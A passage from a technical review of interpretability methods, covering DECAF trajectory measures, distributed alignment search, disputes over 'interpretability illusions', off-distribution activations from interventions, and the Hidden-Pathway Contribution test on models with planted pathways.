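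The method also worked on Covertype, a tabular dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. For this test, You added an artificial factor to the data and a context that could alter the factor's effect. The table gives rank correlations with the behaviour of 135 linear, tree-based and neural classifiers on held-out data.

| Behaviour | DECAF component | Magnitude | Final difference |
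|---|---|---|---|
| Effect stays the same in the other context | 0.864 (evidence) | 0.804 | 0.657 |
| Effect reverses | 0.987 (contradiction) | −0.207 | −0.001 |
| Factor with negligible final effect changes predictions in the other context | 0.974 (fragility) | 0.588 | 0.148 |

Much of the improvement comes from keeping the sign of the response. The signed net response correlated at 0.878 with preserved effects, slightly higher than evidence did. A measure of opposed response reached 0.974 for reversals and 0.965 for changed predictions in the other context, nearly matching contradiction and fragility.

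The components followed what the models learned, even when that differed from the pattern in the training data. Data with a reversed effect produced real reversals in 82% of cases for random forests and 74% for neural networks, but none for logistic regression. A logistic regression without interaction terms gives the factor the same effect on the log-odds in every context, so it can't learn a reversal.

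The best-known result comes from ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with interchangeable backgrounds. You assembled 72 classifiers and defined three behaviours without using the DECAF components:

- For evidence, a new background had to change a correct prediction or lower the true class's probability by at least 0.20.
- For contradiction, the model had to switch to the class associated with the new background.
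- For fragility, the final difference had to be below 0.02, and a separate corruption such as blur or noise had to change the prediction or shift the probability by at least 0.20.

You then compared cases that showed different behaviours but had magnitudes within 5% of each other. In 8,289 such comparisons across 32 models, the largest component agreed with an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for magnitude alone.

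This gap overstates how much the trajectory adds. A single magnitude can't favour one of three labels, so its score was bound to be near one third. The fragility behaviour also uses the same 0.02 cutoff as DECAF. Any pair with that behaviour has a negligible final difference, so the routing rule automatically classifies its whole response as fragility. A comparison within narrow bands of magnitude showed a smaller improvement, from an average AUROC of 0.517 to 0.677.

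One of the supporting results is also hard to interpret. You reports that fragility identified pairs sensitive to the separate corruptions with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.433 for magnitude, and says the comparison was among pairs with negligible final differences. But fragility equals magnitude by definition on each of those pairs, so the two should rank them identically. Perhaps the comparison included other pairs, or the magnitudes combined responses to more than one change of background.

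Image attribution gives a clearer measure of what the path adds to the final difference. A test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ranked the parts by evidence and compared the ranking with the effects of altering them in a different way. Using nine stages gave a rank correlation of 0.406, compared with 0.324 for the final difference alone. On ImageNet, where the evaluation deleted image patches in the same way as the method did, the correlations were 0.379 and 0.371. The intermediate stages therefore helped more when the ranking was used to predict the effect of a new intervention. Even on FunnyBirds, though, they made the ranking slightly worse for one of the three architectures.

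### From inputs to internal features

DECAF's results depend on the path. An experiment on ImageNet-9 compared two paths to the same final images, revealing each image either gradually as a whole or patch by patch (You). Revealing patches increased the magnitude about 1.8 times and fragility more than four times, while evidence hardly changed. Rankings of models by magnitude correlated at only 0.17 to 0.26 between the two paths, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for rankings by evidence. A claim that one model is more fragile than another should therefore specify the path, and ideally hold on several.

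All these experiments changed inputs, so using DECAF on an internal feature is an extension that still needs testing. A researcher could keep the rest of the network running on $x^+$, start one site at its average activation $\bar h$, and move it in step towards its values $h^+$ and $h^-$ on the two inputs. With $Y$ as the margin, the signed response would be

$$r(t) = Y\big(x^+, \bar h + t(h^+ - \bar h)\big) - Y\big(x^+, \bar h + t(h^- - \bar h)\big).$$

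At $t = 1$, this is the negative of the natural indirect effect of changing $x^+$ to $x^-$. The intermediate activations may be off-distribution, as half-revealed images are. The threshold would also have to suit the scale of the margin.

The word "fragility" would also need care, because DECAF uses it only for responses on pairs with a negligible final difference. Suppose the response is 0.9 at the first three stages and 0.1 at the end. DECAF counts the whole response as evidence, although most of the effect appears only in partly revealed states. Conversely, the factor that DECAF labels fragile in Covertype can have a consistent effect in another context, which may mean the model uses it conditionally. You states that the label doesn't identify a cause, which could be an unnatural input, a nearby decision boundary or poor calibration. A size-matched null at each stage would help separate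 these cases, since DECAF alone can't show whether a perturbation with unrelated content would produce the same trajectory.

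## Right answers produced through pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce exactly the answer that a feature's content predicts without showing how the model normally reaches that answer. It may create an activation that no natural input produces, and that activation may engage parts of the network that natural inputs leave unused. A control that uses random vectors of the same size does little to rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to engage the same unused parts as a deliberately chosen one.

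### Permutation and extrapolation

An older version of this problem comes from statistics. Researchers often measure how much a model depends on an input variable by permuting that variable's values across observations, much as Fisher and colleagues did. Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou argued that this is misleading when variables are correlated. Permuting one of them creates combinations that hardly ever occur in the data, so the model has to extrapolate, and the importance score partly reflects its predictions for those combinations.

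Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every real observation. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$ then make identical predictions on all the data. If permutation changes $x_2$ from 1 to 3 in an observation where $x_1$ is 1, $f$ still predicts 1 but $g$ predicts −9. Permutation therefore makes $g$ seem to depend heavily on $x_2$ and $f$ not at all.

The numbers in an activation depend on one another. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching single coordinates can create unnatural activations even when both inputs belong to the same class. For example, if the activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. With enough patches,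 the same happens for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

### How distributed alignment search works

The risk grows when a researcher searches for the intervention that works best, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns the rotation for a distributed interchange intervention, which exchanges only some of the rotated coordinates between a source run and a base run. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to lower the loss $-\log p(c)$ over many pairs, where $c$ is the answer that the causal model predicts after the exchange. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs.

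With a single direction $d$ of length 1, the exchange produces

$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + d\,d^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Boundless DAS, the version used in the Alpaca experiment, also learns how many coordinates to exchange. In every version, the loss depends only on the answer, so a direction that produces the right answer through computation the model does not normally use scores just as well as one that carries the variable in normal runs.

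### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how two directions that do nothing separately can combine to form such a direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively, and adds the results to get the output.

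The first value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces part of the activation with the same part from a run on 5.

| Part copied | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
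| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row gives the predicted answer without changing the third value, which normally carries the number. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the mixed direction, entirely because of the first value. Adding that difference back along the same direction raises the first and second values by 2 each. The second value is now 2, which no input produces, and the output weight doubles it.

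A transformer's MLP blocks can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 values, then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the recipient's-name task to find a direction for the order of the two names. They searched the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the correct name's lead, as a percentage of the original lead. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name tends to come out ahead.

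| Part patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, and copying the whole activation slightly helped the correct name. In the residual stream, patching the full direction, patching it without the disconnected part, and copying the whole activation all had similar effects. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so the researchers instead removed the part that doesn't affect where three name-copying heads attend. The residual direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues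 therefore say that DAS can find both faithful and misleading directions, and they recommend using it on the residual stream.

The researchers expect misleading directions to be common. Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it. An MLP between them receives the feature, so some of its disconnected directions will probably vary with it. The MLP's output weights can also write almost any vector to the residual stream, so some other direction can imitate the feature. Intervening on a mixture of these two directions should then change the model's output, whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. In one test, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a strong effect.

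### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which argues that removing the disconnected part can also discredit good explanations. Their example is the third value of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8, while patching with the full direction gives 5.

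This calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line spanned by the remaining part, which means rescaling that part to length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would strengthen the objection, but it brings the output back to 5. It also does so for the mixed direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions on this network. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and the supposedly faithful one only 20%. The objection to the test therefore holds on this example, but not for the reason given in the footnote. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this network artificial, because rotating the hidden values makes the mixed direction look like the faithful one.

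Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs move activations in many directions, and that nothing prevents some of this movement from being in directions that later weights ignore. A representation that the network uses may therefore have a large disconnected part, so they regard these effects as facts about the network's geometry.

The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result is large enough to matter. The direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the lead without visibly changing behaviour. But GPT-2's average lead on this task was about 3.5 logits, so the 46.7% reduction is about 1.6 logits, enough to cut the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share one signal,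 and that three components with this effect would together reverse the answer.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer. The criticism doesn't apply to the recipient's-name experiment, which was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

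The −8% for the whole MLP is harder to explain away. If the block passed on the order of the names, copying its entire activation should help the wrong name at least a little. Two parts of the MLP might carry the order and cancel each other. The small network has such a pair, since patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by −4 and patching along the mixed direction changes it by +4. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out in GPT-2, but they find it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components would contain signals that cancel almost exactly.

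### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, extend the comparison with the whole activation to many models and sites. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the margin. For small changes, the effects of patching along a full set of perpendicular directions $d_j$ add up to the effect of patching everything:

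$$\sum_j (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot \Delta) = w\cdot\Delta.$$

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the other directions, taken together, push the output back. When all pairs of inputs share the same $w$ and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the average $\Delta$, the largest effect of a single direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole. In the last activation before the output, the median angle was 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers, for which the formula gives 3.3. The best direction lies halfway between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction to which the output responds.

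At that last activation, copying the whole vector has the same effect as replacing the input, which is the total effect. DAS with its usual loss exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0 depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the total effect rather than exceeding it, the effect of DAS differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

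In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. The gap between DAS and the whole activation was much larger at some other sites. In a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86% of the total effect, compared with 10% for the whole activation. When the researchers held all later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9%, so nearly all of it depended on changing where the model attended.

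Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation beside every learned effect, attributing any excess to the chosen direction, and repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. They advise against treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site if the whole activation has no effect. But their comparison measures the size of an effect, not its mechanism. The mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' work would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated would show an excess because its effect is larger than that of the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

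### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues ask how often interventions produce off-distribution activations, and when this matters. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They compared natural and changed activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For all three methods, the distance between natural and changed activations was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations.

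Grant and colleagues call this divergence harmless if it does not affect the claim the researcher wants to make. For example, if the rest of the network uses only the sign of a number, changing that number from 2 to 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the network processes it in the same way. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning computation that is inactive on natural inputs. The classification depends on the claim, so a hidden pathway that undermines a conclusion about the model's normal mechanism may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

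In one example, three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, which is never positive on natural inputs. The average difference between class A and class B activations is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to either of the two natural class B activations changes the output to class A, as predicted. For $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, the change comes from the first unit, which is also active for some real members of class A. For $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, it comes entirely from the third unit, a pathway the model does not use on natural inputs.

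Moving the second result to the nearest average of class A activations turns the third unit off, and the answer is no longer A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. However, an average of real activations is not always a safe reference. This one lies halfway between the two natural class A activations, so it is also unnatural, and the network doesn't assign it to class A.

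A hidden pathway may also change the model's answer only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. After the intervention, the answer stays A until the signal exceeds 0.75, then changes to C. With natural activations, it changes only when the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would not notice the difference.

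To reduce divergence, they add a term to the DAS loss. If the exchange is supposed to produce a plural subject in the present tense, they average natural activations that have both properties and call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$. The counterfactual latent loss penalises distance from it:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

In the Alpaca experiment, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. An experiment on a synthetic task replaced the usual DAS loss with a version of the term applied only to the coordinates that carried the variables. The Earth Mover's Distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with almost no change in accuracy, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

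The term penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and they leave open how to tell harmless divergence from pernicious divergence.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026) solve this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks are subject-verb agreement and continuing sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

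Each version of a model contains 24 planted units in an MLP layer after the intervention. A unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u\cdot\tilde x - b),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the layer's input at the final token, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and becomes active only when an intervention pushes the network beyond that value. Half of the directions are ones in which the layer's input normally varies a great deal, and the other half are ones in which it hardly varies. Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway:

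- In the silent kind, new units write directly to the output.
- In the hijacked kind, each unit drives one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- In the distributed kind, each unit's signal is spread over 64 such neurons.
- In the in-range kind, the signal is spread over 128 neurons, and a limit keeps each one within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, average differences at up to five times their natural size, and DAS directions. Because they could switch the planted pathways off, they could label every intervention exactly. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer with the pathways on but not with them off.

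### Flags based on distance

A common precaution is to measure how far the changed activation lies from natural ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the reward models used in training chatbots, does this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(\hat h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat h - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. A step counts for more in a direction where natural activations vary little. If a patch lies far from the natural activations, the library classifies it as harmless when its effect is small and pernicious when its effect is large.

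The second part of this rule is hard to justify, since changing a feature that the model relies on should also have a large effect. A patch can also reach a hidden pathway while staying close to natural activations. Liu and Chen tested whether distance could pick out wrong-mechanism successes from all the successful interventions, which is where it would be most useful. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local surface of natural activations had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

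Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, whereas genuine successes often need larger ones. A researcher can't just reverse the rule and distrust the closer activations, because on agreement in Pythia-6.9B the same two measures had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was no more consistent, ranging from 0.28 to 0.82. Distance did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions, so it can help identify interventions that activate a planted pathway, but it doesn't reliably show which successes to distrust.

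### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative is to test the computation after the intervention. They first record the range of every later MLP neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\mathrm{LD}_\Pi$ is the difference with these limits, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

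$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\,|\mathrm{LD}(x)|},$$

where the median is over natural prompts. Suppose an intervention gives "are" a lead of 3 and a typical natural lead is 4. If the limits turn the lead into −1, HPC is 4/4 = 1, and the answer depended on activity outside the natural range. If the lead only drops to 2.8, HPC is 0.05.

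The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijacked and distributed kinds, which push individual neurons outside their ranges.

| Model and task | Mahalanobis, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | Projected HPC, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.65–0.73 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.77–0.82 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
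| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.66–0.69 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.46–0.50 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.60–0.61 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.58 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32–0.38 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.28–0.32 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC works well on visible pathways, but partly because of how the experiment is designed. For the silent kind, keeping a planted unit within its natural range means holding it at zero, which is almost the same operation that defines the labels. The figures are also averages over separate configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled interventions across configurations, the scores for visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task fell to between 0.68 and 0.77.

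In-range pathways are the harder test because no single neuron has an unusual activation. The last column shows results for a version of HPC that moves each layer's activation to the surface formed by its 30 nearest natural neighbours before applying the limits. This version detects many unnatural combinations in the Pythia models and in Qwen on the agreement task. For Qwen on the gender task, no method Liu and Chen tried was reliably better than chance, and they describe the in-range case as unsolved.

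### DAS and the planted pathways

DAS often found the planted pathways. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, which supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. On agreement, where the models have a stronger signal of their own, the pathways supplied that much in only 0.2% to 7% of successes in GPT-2, but in 47% to 76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways much less, for 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task.

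They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions in which activations varied most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 12% to 26% of GPT-2's gender examples with visible pathways, and each success depended mainly on a planted pathway. A researcher who knew only the success rate might have concluded that the remaining directions also carried gender.

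Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped the unrestricted search. On GPT-2's gender task, the penalty lowered the share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. In the restricted search, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways. This suggests that a penalty can steer DAS towards a normal mechanism only if the search has access to one.

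Liu and Chen deliberately made the pathways strong. For most kinds, exceeding a unit's threshold by one natural standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often hidden pathways occur naturally.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also computed HPC in the original models and counted an intervention as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. For full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task. Restricted DAS produced no suspicious successes in GPT-2 or Pythia, even though it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that success with an unexpected direction can mean that the information is spread over many directions.

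In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender were suspicious when one direction of high variation was excluded. With four directions excluded, the counts were 47 of 155 and 8 of 69. All of these suspicious successes came from interventions at the final token, where full patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. These interventions pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because an unmodified model has no switch that would confirm the mechanism. Later layers may also react to the limits on neurons, which could make HPC too high.

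Wrong-mechanism successes could be more common in the other models than the low rates suggest. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. HPC also limits only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that holding attention fixed removed 58% of the amount by which DAS exceeded whole-activation patching across their six models. Many of the effects they describe could therefore exist in GPT-2 and Pythia without raising HPC.
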